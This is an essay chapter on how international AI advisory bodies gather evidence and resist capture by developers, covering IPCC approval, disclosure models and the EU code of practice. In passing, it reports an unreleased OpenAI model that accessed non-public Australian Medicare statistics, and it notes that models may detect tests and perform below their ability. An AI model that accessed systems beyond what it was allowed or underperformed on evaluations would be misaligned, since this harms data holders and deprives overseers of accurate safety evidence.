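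The authors can therefore block a false sentence, but they have much less power to stop governments from deleting a true one. At a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, governments considered a passage on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter behind it, wrote in an open letter to the organisers that delegates would approve the passage only after nearly three-quarters of its text was removed, including almost all the explanations and examples. Objections from one or two countries were sometimes enough to remove a sentence. Many of the delegates also negotiated climate treaties for their governments, and they objected to anything that might weaken their position in those negotiations.

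His account comes from an author whose text was cut, but the draft and the approved version are both available to compare. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this is better evidence of capture than most bodies produce, because the scientists' draft provides a baseline, the approved version visibly departs from it, and a witness saw who asked for the changes. It is harder to show that the public lost much, since the full chapter kept the missing material and anyone could read it.

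Defenders of line-by-line approval reply that losing some passages is acceptable because the process commits governments to the findings that remain. A minister whose delegation has accepted every sentence cannot easily dismiss the summary later as the opinion of foreign scientists, and negotiators can start from a shared account of the evidence.

That commitment is only political, and it can fail quickly. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. All four belonged to the panel that had approved the summary. But they did not dispute particular sentences, and the report still greatly influenced climate policy, so the defenders are probably right that approval makes findings harder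 to attack.

Line-by-line approval would also delay reports on frontier AI. An IPCC assessment takes several years, while a description of what the leading AI models can do may be out of date in months. The UN Panel avoids this delay because governments don't approve its reports.

### Letting the authors decide

The International AI Safety Report protects its authors more than the IPCC does. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 30 governments, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, have nominated representatives to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. These representatives can point out errors or argue for a different emphasis, but the chair and the writers have full discretion over the content.

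This arrangement is also faster than having governments approve each text. The writers published the first full report in January 2025, two short updates that autumn, and a second full report in February 2026. Getting 30 governments to approve four texts in just over a year would have been hard.

Governments do not approve the final text, so taking part does not mean they accept its findings. The lack of government approval also gives more power to those involved earlier. The chair's choice of writers matters more when nobody can overrule them, and the secretariat, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, sees every draft. Bengio, the chair, has publicly argued that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous. Readers who disagree with him cannot rely on an approval meeting and have to judge for themselves whether the report treats other views fairly.

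The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a compromise for the UN Panel in 2025. States would review a report and could add footnotes recording their disagreement, but they could not change the experts' text. A government that disliked an example would have to publish its objection, whereas a delegate in Berlin could have the example removed.

Allowing footnotes also makes a report less likely to be blocked. If each of 193 states independently had a 1% chance of adding a footnote to record an objection, the average report would carry about two. If the text required consensus, the same objections would block it 86% of the time.

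A government might, however, add a footnote to a well-supported finding simply to make it look disputed. The experts could reduce this problem by publishing a short reply beside each footnote. A footnote from the United States or China would also discourage some other governments from acting on the finding, whatever its merits. Nobody can do much about that, but it is better for readers to know that a powerful state objected than to find a bland sentence and wonder why.

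### A duty to respond

Even a strong text may have no effect. Defenders of citizens' assemblies want sponsors to promise a public answer to each recommendation, and some expert bodies are already legally entitled to one. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order changes. When it makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, however, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, and the public can read the reply. It must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give reasons for any refusal.

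A duty like this leaves the government free to refuse, but it can no longer reject advice by saying nothing, which is the easiest way to do it. An official has to read the recommendation, work out a position and put it in writing, and journalists or a legislature can return to that position after the next accident. The reasons given for a refusal may also show the advisers that their proposal was impractical.

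Requiring an answer also affects how advisers write. The Dialogue's co-chairs called investment and cooperation "essential", but they addressed the statement to no one, so nobody can answer it. A recommendation that needs an answer has to name who should act and describe the action clearly enough for a reader to tell whether it has happened. Aneja and Gupta's complaint about missing actors would be much harder to make about such a text.

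A government that must answer each recommendation has more reason to weaken it before it is adopted, and a consensus rule lets it do so. It might even propose recommendations it has already carried out. The duty to respond therefore works best when independent authors control the wording and governments control only their replies.

Officials can still send empty replies, such as a promise to keep the matter under review. The Transportation Safety Board deals with this by grading replies as acceptable or unacceptable. If it sees no prospect of change, it can close a recommendation and record the response as unacceptable.

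An international body would find it harder to get replies. The General Assembly could ask its members to answer the UN Panel or a citizens' assembly, but it could not force them, and it has even less power over developers. But it could publish a table of recommendations with a column for each government's or company's answer, leaving the cell blank if none arrived.

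## What regulated companies know and what they will tell

A consultative body needs facts that only developers have, but if it relies on developers for them, it will mostly hear what suits them. Two results in economics from the early 1980s help show how serious this problem is, one for claims that the body cannot check and the other for evidence that it can.

### What developers hold

| What the developer holds | What a body could learn from it | What outsiders can see without the developer's help |
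|---|---|---|
| Results of safety tests | Which dangerous tasks a model can do, and how well its safeguards work | Published results, and their own tests of released models |
| Incident logs | How often models misbehave, and what staff did about it | Damage that a victim happens to notice |
| Unreleased models | What the next products will be able to do | Almost nothing |
| Training plans | Which risks may arise in the coming year | Some purchases of chips and data centres |

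According to the UN Panel's preliminary report, private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. Companies therefore make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed a certain level of risk, but they choose that level themselves and no outsider verifies it.

Developers don't know everything about their own models. The Panel notes that a model may detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. A developer can then report a falsely reassuring result in good faith.

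### How Australia found out

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics on a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing its training after the attack on Hugging Face. It told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the incident, by email to a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the incident when they met.

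The incident seems to have done little damage. OpenAI says the agent saw no personal health records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the consequences for privacy minor, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. But Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. This may well be true, but a company that wanted to delay bad news could say the same.

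Looking for such incidents is also expensive. OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 specialised processors to help review roughly 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. It has notified more than 100 organisations so far. The UN Panel has 40 unpaid members and could not carry out such a review even if OpenAI gave it the data.

Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The members of parliament had little choice but to accept this. Both companies admitted that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, which relays a Reuters report.

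### Claims that nobody can check

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a biased adviser can credibly say. Suppose a body recommends how strict the rules for a new model should be, and governments follow its advice. The model's risk is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The developer knows the value, but the body does not.

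The body wants the strictness of the rules to equal the risk, while the developer wants it to be 0.1 lower. If the risk is 0.6, for example, the body wants a strictness of 0.6 and the developer wants 0.5. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants. The developer can say anything about the risk, and the body cannot check whether it is true.

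The body could not believe an exact report. If it took reports at face value, a developer with a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5 and get the rule it wanted. The body would expect this and add 0.1 to every report, the developer would then understate the risk by 0.2, and so on.

A vaguer report can be believable. Suppose the developer says only whether the risk is below or above 0.7. If the body believes the report, its best rule is the middle of the range, which is 0.35 for "below 0.7" and 0.85 for "above 0.7". The developer must then choose between these two rules and does best by telling the truth.

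| True risk | Rule the developer wants | Distance from 0.35 | Distance from 0.85 | What it says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Below 0.7 |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Below 0.7 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Either |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Above 0.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Above 0.7 |

A developer with a risk of 0.75 admits that its risk is high because otherwise the rule would be 0.35, which is laxer than the developer itself wants.

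The cutoff has to be 0.7. For any cutoff *c*, the body's two rules are *c*/2 and (1 + *c*)/2, and the point halfway between them is *c*/2 + 0.25. A developer whose risk is exactly *c* wants a rule of *c* − 0.1, and it must be indifferent between the two messages:

*c* − 0.1 = *c*/2 + 0.25, so *c* = 0.7

If the body learned nothing, it would choose 0.5 every time, and its mean squared error would be 1/12, or about 0.083. With two messages, the risk falls in the lower range 70% of the time and in the upper range 30% of the time. The error within a range is its length squared, divided by 12:

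0.7 × 0.7²/12 + 0.3 × 0.3²/12 ≈ 0.031

So the developer's advice can remove more than half of the error, but not all of it. Adding a third message would not help. The developer stays honest only if each range is longer than the one above it by four times the gap, or 0.4 here, so three ranges would need a total length of more than 1.2.

The result depends heavily on how far apart the two sides are.

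| Gap between developer and body | Most messages the body can believe | Body's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact reports | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | None that says anything | 0.083 |

These are best cases, because the body might instead ignore everything the developer says, which would leave the developer no reason to say anything useful.

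In the model, a warning from the developer gives the body more information than a reassurance does. A report that the risk is above 0.7 narrows it to a range of 0.3, while a report that it is below 0.7 leaves a range of 0.7. The body should therefore take a developer's warning that its own AI model is dangerous more seriously than a claim that it is fairly safe. One exception is a company that wants strict rules because they would burden its rivals more, which gives it a reason to overstate the risk.

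The developer also loses from its lack of credibility. Its mean squared loss is 0.041 with two messages, but would be 0.01 if it always told the truth and the body believed it. A developer would therefore gain if it could commit to telling the truth, which may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia that they would welcome mandatory reporting. They may also have wanted to calm an angry parliament.

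The same arithmetic gives some support to self-regulation. If the body let the developer choose the rule, every rule would be 0.1 too lax and the squared error would be 0.01, compared with 0.031 when the body listens to the developer and decides for itself. Letting the developer choose also produces a smaller error than deciding without any information, as long as the gap between their preferred rules is below about 0.29. But the body would have to know that the gap is small, and it would have to learn this from the developer.

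Developers' interests probably differ from the public's more on some subjects than on others. Both want to prevent thieves from stealing a dangerous model, so a consultative body can learn a lot by asking developers about security. But the two may disagree sharply about whether to delay a profitable release, and a developer's opinion on that may be worth very little.

### Evidence that the body can check

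Paul Milgrom reached a much more hopeful result in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) for a setting in which the adviser can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

Suppose a developer has tested a model and rated its danger from 1 to 5, with each rating equally likely, and wants the body to think the danger is low. If developers never showed their results, the body would assume the average, 3, so a developer with a 1 or a 2 would do better to show its rating. The body would then assume that a silent developer had a 3, 4 or 5, which average 4, so a developer with a 3 would show its rating too. That would leave only 4 and 5, which average 4.5, so a developer with a 4 would also show its rating. Only a developer with a 5 would stay silent, and the body could infer the 5 from the silence.

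But this works only if the body knows that the developer has a result to show. Suppose developers run the test only half the time, and one that hasn't run it cannot prove this. Out of ten equally likely cases, five have no test and five have the results 1 to 5. If developers hide the 4 and the 5, the body meets silence in seven cases, and the average danger in these is

(5 × 3 + 4 + 5)/7 ≈ 3.4

A developer that scores 3 still gains by disclosing the result, but one that scores 4 or 5 does better by staying silent and passing for a developer that hasn't run the test. The body therefore never sees the two worst results. If developers ran the test nine times out of ten, only those that scored 5 would gain by staying silent, because the body would estimate a silent developer's score at about 4.3.

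Australia was in a weaker position than the body in this example. Before 10 September it did not know that an incident had happened, so it could not infer anything from silence about the incident.

A consultative body can reduce this problem without legal powers by finding out which tests exist before it asks for the results. A general invitation to share evidence lets a developer choose what to send. If the body asks whether the developer ran a particular test on a particular model, and then publishes the question, a refusal is much easier to interpret. But a developer may refuse even when the results are good, because detailed results on biological weapons could help an attacker and training methods are valuable trade secrets. As long as honest companies also have reasons to refuse, companies that are concealing bad results will be harder to identify.

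### The UN Panel's own evidence

The Panel's preliminary report says that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It concludes that without rigorous outside assessment, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

Tucker and colleagues agree with the warning but argue that the Panel ignores it. They say the Panel relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them for its claims about what AI can do. This evidence includes benchmark scores and an estimate of how quickly the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. They think the Panel should explain how it accounts for where this evidence comes from.

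The request for an explanation is fair, but the criticism may overstate the developers' role. The report's chart of benchmark scores uses data from Epoch AI, a research organisation, not a developer. But the chart shows the best published score for each test, and developers may have reported some of those scores themselves.

The Panel would also have to correct different claims in different ways. Developers want customers to think their models are capable and regulators to think they are safe. If they exaggerate, the Panel will overestimate what AI can do and underestimate the risk, and being equally sceptical of all company claims would not fix both errors. The Panel would do better to state, for each important finding, who ran the test, who paid for it and who, if anyone, has repeated it. This would complement the public declarations of interests that the Panel's critics want, because even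 a member with no ties to industry may have only a company's figures to work with.

Such labels would also discourage officials from overselling the report. When it was released, Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in a UN statement that the realities it described were now "independently verified". That claim is too strong for any finding that rests on tests only a developer could run.

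The Panel says regular dialogue between developers, governments and scientists is critical, and suggests the UN as one possible host. Such dialogue could help on subjects where their interests are close. Where their interests are further apart, Crawford and Sobel's result suggests that more meetings will add little unless participants can check what the companies say.

### Too much information

Developers can also gain an advantage by telling a body too much. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this information capture, in which well-funded regulated parties submit so much technical material that they gain control over the decision. Officials struggle to find what matters in it, and smaller groups cannot afford to respond.

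An international body with few staff would be easy to overwhelm. One person spending 20 minutes on each of the Global Dialogue's 1,532 written submissions would need about 510 hours, or nearly 13 working weeks, to read them all, and 20 minutes is not enough to check a technical claim.

Evidence on whether companies do this in AI policy is only starting to appear. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined comments that people and organisations had sent to US federal agencies about AI. The University of Washington researchers found 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information across ten agencies. They dropped the 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and then removed near-duplicates from mass campaigns and files without readable text, which left 2,664.

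The researchers used a language model to extract the sources cited in each comment. They tested it on about 100 documents they had marked by hand, and it scored between 0.81 and 0.86 out of 1 on an accuracy measure that counts both missed and false citations. They then compared six types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and for differences between organisations and between requests.

The study found evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical literature. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Only individuals cited less than businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

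Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, and government documents more than twice as often. The researchers suggest a division of labour, in which companies speak from experience and their associations make the legal case.

Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 38 made 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen of these were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. They conclude that the danger of information capture through comments comes from a few organisations, in any sector, that repeatedly submit their own evidence.

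In an exploratory comparison, 64% of businesses' citations to their own research were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. The paper's table gives a self-citation share of 16% for businesses and 40% for universities, which contradicts the claim in its discussion that businesses cite their own research most often.

The study is good evidence against the simple claim that companies bury regulators in academic papers, but it does not test Wagner's theory very well. Her concern was volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes much of its effect. Businesses were also the largest group in the sample, with 709 comments. Citations are only one kind of evidence, and a company may cite nothing when it describes an internal test result that outsiders cannot check.

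Tran and colleagues say they do not know how the citations affected regulators, since many of the proposals have not led to rules. They also note that companies can influence policy in other ways, such as lobbying and testifying to Congress. An international body cannot assume that the submissions it receives would look the same, but it could copy the method at little expense and publish a breakdown of who cited what.

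### Making companies report

A legal duty to report incidents would address the Australian problem most directly. Albanese's government ordered a rapid review of the breach, and on 10 November he accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One was that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This is weaker than what Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, which was that Australia would require AI companies to report hacks. The recommendation creates no duty yet and sets no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. The government plans an AI bill for 2027 and a regulator that could impose large penalties.

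The designers of a reporting system have many details to settle. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine cases from industries where safety is critical, identifies seven:

- the purpose of the system
- who sends reports and who receives them
- which types of incident it covers
- whether it covers near misses or only actual harm
- how the authorities enforce it
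- whether people can report anonymously
- what happens after a report arrives.

The choice of whether to cover near misses would have mattered in June. A rule limited to serious harm might not have applied to the breach, which apparently exposed no personal data.

A reporting deadline can also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because it usually runs from the time a company discovers one. OpenAI found the June breach because it went back through its records. Head Topics reports that in Australia, companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. This would make searching less risky, but a careless company would still have little to report. A good system therefore also needs a duty to monitor, and the Australian government is considering an obligation to identify and manage serious risks.

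A consultative body cannot impose either duty, because both require legislation and penalties. It could ask national regulators to pass on the reports they receive. It would then have better information than a developer would volunteer, but it would depend on governments to share reports that might embarrass their own companies.

### Testing by outsiders

Outside tests replace a developer's claim with someone else's result. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed an international organisation of developers and outside evaluators to coordinate such tests and develop standards from them. They worried that existing evaluators were too few and not independent enough. Their September 2023 list of evaluators, which they did not claim was complete, had six organisations on it. One of the paper's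 authors worked for one of the six, Apollo Research.

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission faces a smaller version of the body's dilemma, because the developer may not invite it back if it publishes harsh results. A body that assigned evaluators would reduce this pressure, but only if developers had agreed to accept whichever evaluators it chose.

Evaluators also need access to more than a model's answers. Those answers show how the model behaves when it may detect that it is being tested. The UN Panel describes methods that examine a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, but outsiders can use these on closed models only if developers give them much more access than usual.

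Governments can demand this access in exchange for letting companies operate or sell in their countries. In October an Australian parliamentary committee recommended making early access for security agencies a condition of letting companies train new models in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents and safety findings. The UN Panel has no territory or market to offer, and it lacks the secure premises and computing power to run the tests itself. It can use results from national safety institutes if the institutes are allowed to publish them.

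### Opposed advisers and whistleblowers

A body can also consult advisers who want different things. In Crawford and Sobel's example, the body could hear from a safety group as well as the developer. The safety group knows the true risk but wants rules 0.1 stricter than the body does. If each adviser sends one of two messages, then in equilibrium the safety group switches messages at a risk of 0.2 and the developer at 0.8. The body can then tell whether the risk is below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.8, or above 0.8, which reduces its mean squared error from 0.031 to 0.019.

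Consulting opposed advisers works only if the safety group knows as much as the developer, and it usually doesn't. The group can find errors in a published test and propose better tests, but it cannot reveal a result it has never seen. A rival developer understands the technology better and might be willing to point out a competitor's mistakes, but the two companies will often want the same thing from regulators. Opposed advisers are therefore most useful when combined with disclosure or outside testing, which gives them evidence to argue about.

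Employees know what their company has withheld. A whistleblower could have told Australia about the breach in August, and one report would have been enough to prompt questions. But an employee who speaks up may lose her job or be sued. She needs legal protection, a confidential way to send documents and someone with the authority to investigate. A consultative body could provide the confidential channel, but it would have to rely on national governments for the rest, including the government of the country where the developer is based.

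The prospect of a leak also gives a developer no reason to disclose first if the only consequence is that the body learns the truth. At worst, staying silent leaves the developer where disclosure would have. The company has to face some further penalty for its silence. A regulator could impose a fine, while a consultative body could publish what happened and trust the company less in future. Public criticism might be enough for a developer that cares about its reputation, but the body would first have to confirm the leak, and the company would still hold the records.

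## How developers can steer a body

A developer can influence a body's advice by withholding facts, or by supplying its questions, its people and sometimes its whole design. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, tried to find out which methods AI companies actually use.

### What 17 interviews found

The four researchers, from Harvard and the research institute RAND, chose interviews because most information about corporate influence is private. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at US think tanks, campaign groups and a foundation, and four with experts at European and British think tanks. They did not contact anyone working at the time for a developer of general-purpose models.

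The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy, asked for additions, and then asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time. The results for nine of these methods were as follows.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | An example from the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies' own safety policies become the starting point for rules |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
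| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Politicians want to be near "the cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Companies may be stalling work on standards |
| Information overload | 1 | Many companies commented on a US risk framework |
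| Private threats | 0 | None |

The counts show how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how much influence developers exerted through it. Agenda-setting also covers a very wide range of activity, from talk of an arms race with China to the choice of safety metrics, so an expert could easily think of an example. The experts were commenting mainly on US policy, and Wei and colleagues warn that capture in international institutions may look very different.

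Most of the experts did not think that US policy had been captured. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might have struggled to agree on a baseline for measuring capture. By contrast, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms and urged policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. But on Carpenter and Moss's test, lobbying and hiring former officials do not by themselves count as capture, however often companies do them.

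### Five ways in

A company can set a body's agenda without attending its meetings. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out what the company would do as its models became more dangerous, and several developers made voluntary commitments to the White House. One expert told Wei and colleagues that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. The EU later required providers that sign its code of practice to write a similar safety framework for their most powerful models. This may well be a good approach, but companies had proposed it before most public bodies had decided what questions to ask.

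Companies can also draw attention towards some uses of AI and away from others. An AI ethics researcher complained that the focus on generated text and images lets military, police and surveillance uses escape notice. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details because they have far more data than anyone else. This is a problem for a scientific panel, which exists to discuss technical details, but its members can at least choose which details to discuss if they do so early. An executive at a European think tank thought the period before anyone drafts a proposal might be the most important, because that is when the framing is set. A body that first consults the public on a finished draft has missed that period, as have most of the public deliberations that companies pay for.

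Lobbying is easier to measure. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of the AI lobbyists in Washington. One expert said that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with the industry. Companies have since begun to spend on elections as well. Semafor's *Debatable* reports that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all begun to spend money on politics to influence AI rules.

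The member governments of an international advisory body face elections, and a lobbyist may find it easier to persuade one of them than to persuade the body. Trade associations' statements seem to express the consensus of an industry, to which governments often defer, but the largest members may have written them. Several companies have also supported regulation in public and opposed it in private. A body could make this harder by publishing its correspondence, but it cannot publish what a company tells a minister.

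Research funding works more slowly. University laboratories often can't afford the computing power to study large models, so they depend on companies for it and may choose projects that suit the supplier. Funding can also work without changing anyone's mind. As the former congressional staffer explained, companies can find academics who already agree with them and support them with professorships, advisory posts or paid relief from teaching. These academics may all be honest and independent, but the companies' views will still be better represented among the professors a UN body can choose from. A declaration of interests would reveal the funding, but not the equally good researchers who received none.

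People move from government to AI companies. Two experts mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who joined the French developer Mistral as a co-founder and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act. Another recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had moved to Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. Companies have also helped to pay for technical staff in Congress. The former staffer thought that more technical expertise sometimes made congressional offices less likely to support the most extreme regulation, which could reflect either capture or a better understanding of the subject.

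The experts disagreed about how much these moves mattered in early 2024, and some expected many more once there were rules to interpret. A UN secretariat limited to "existing resources" would find it hard to refuse a company's offer of free engineers.

Prestige is the hardest of the five to regulate. Executives who oppose regulation sometimes dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that only the people who build AI understand it. This argument works because the builders do know a great deal. Summit hosts also want famous chief executives to attend, which makes it harder to demand much of them. The experts suggested few remedies, one of which was to warn officials about the effect.

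### How the EU wrote its code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best-documented case of developers helping to write the advice that applies to them. The AI Act sets legal duties for providers of general-purpose models but leaves much of the detail open, and the code explains how providers can meet those duties. Signing is voluntary and its drafters could not bind anyone, so the process resembled a consultative body, except that its advice was about how to comply with a law.

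Drafting began in September 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and universities joined four working groups, and the Commission appointed 13 experts as the groups' chairs and vice-chairs, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). These experts wrote the drafts, collected comments and revised the text. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN Panel.

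Model providers had an extra way to comment on the code. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists three sources of feedback: a survey, working group meetings and "provider workshops". The workshops were not secret, and there was a reason to hold them, since providers would have to carry out whatever the code required. But campaigners could comment only through the survey and crowded working groups, while providers could also talk to the chairs in smaller meetings.

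*Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, calls civil society's role "Potemkin participation". It cites a private meeting between Google and the Commission in January 2025 and a lobbying paper by Meta. It also argues that the industry won a larger victory in December 2023, when negotiators weakened the Act's binding duties on these models and left important safeguards to a voluntary code.

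*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says that the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access towards the end of the drafting process. The timing matters because other participants have little chance to respond to changes made after the last public draft.

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They alleged conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the two groups said the Commission had not responded to their earlier criticism.

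The industry had a very different impression of who was in charge. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, describes the working groups as led by members of civil society. It opposes the code's second draft and warns of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules".

### What changed between the drafts

The clearest change concerned fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. Earlier drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that providers of the most powerful models must assess. The third draft, of March 2025, moved risks to fundamental rights to a second list, which providers could choose to consider.

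Civil society groups objected, in a joint letter published by the digital-rights organisation CDT (2025), that the code now departed from the international scientific report on AI safety, which accepts that general-purpose AI can endanger fundamental rights. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters explained that developers cannot know all the ways customers will use a model, so the companies that build products with it should answer for violations. This is a reasonable argument about who can prevent a harm, but a developer would make the same argument.

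The final code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, partly reversed the change. Fundamental rights are still missing from the list of risks that every provider of such a model must assess, but the provider must also use a broad set of factors to draw up its own list of risks the model could pose. The code also lets external evaluators examine the most powerful models, which was one of its most controversial provisions.

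IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, recommending the Code to companies with the words "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs". Her description matches her critics' complaint, although she was trying to persuade companies to sign.

Many companies thought the code did not meet their needs. The trade association CCIA Europe complained of a "disproportionate burden" on the day the code came out (*AI Act*, 2025). A week earlier, 46 chief executives of European companies had asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, according to Tech Policy Press's *EU Rules for General-Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*.

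Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* reports that one day after the code was published, Meta and Google had not decided whether to sign it and OpenAI was still studying the text. By early August about two dozen companies had signed, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code went beyond the Act.

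The code remains voluntary in late 2026, but it matters more than it did when companies signed because the Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models. The Act gave them a one-year grace period, which ended on 2 August 2026. Companies that follow the code have an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act, while Meta has to show this some other way.

### Was the code captured?

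The code does better than most advice on the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test because it has a usable baseline, the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. An elected parliament and the member governments passed the Act, and the definition includes harm to fundamental rights. Anyone can compare the code with it. Many of the code's other provisions, such as how often a provider should repeat a test, have no similar baseline.

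The evidence that the code shifted towards developers is good on fundamental rights and mixed overall. Across the published drafts, risks to fundamental rights moved from a compulsory list to an optional one, and then partly back. The code also kept external evaluation, which it probably would have dropped if it had moved consistently towards developers. Meta would also have had less reason to refuse to sign such a code.

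Companies said openly that they wanted a lighter code, but it is harder to show that they caused the text to soften. It might have softened in the same way if no company had attended a workshop. The drafters gave their own reason for downgrading fundamental rights. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, notes that the Commission was by then cutting red tape to make Europe more competitive, which put the code in a difficult political position. The US government had also written to the Commission to oppose the code.

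The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the campaigners make. Developers had better access than other participants, and one important protection became weaker while they had it. This would be at most weak capture, since the public still seems better off with the code than without it. A record of what each provider asked for in the workshops, and what the chairs changed as a result, would settle much of the argument about whether developers caused the change.

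### Developers as designers

Some developers have gone further and proposed the bodies that would oversee them. In October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Two of its seven authors led AI developers, Mustafa Suleyman at Inflection AI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic. A third, Eric Schmidt, had been chief executive of Google and had founded SCSP, the think tank that proposed giving companies votes in FAIRR.

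They modeled the panel on the IPCC. Experts from around the world, including some from companies, would assess what AI can do, how fast it is improving and what risks it poses. The panel would have stable funding and stay free of commercial bias. It would deal only with safety and security, leave other subjects to other bodies, and avoid acquiring any power to regulate. It would protect companies' intellectual property so that they would feel comfortable sharing detailed information.

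Each of the last three choices could serve a developer's interests. A panel that studies only safety won't write about copyright or jobs, one without power can't stop a release, and one that protects trade secrets may publish very little of what it learns. But there are ordinary reasons for these choices too. The IPCC cannot regulate anyone either, and governments would hardly have joined it if it could. A narrow panel is also easier to staff. Protecting trade secrets is the most troubling of the three choices because the proposal does not explain who would decide what counts as a secret.

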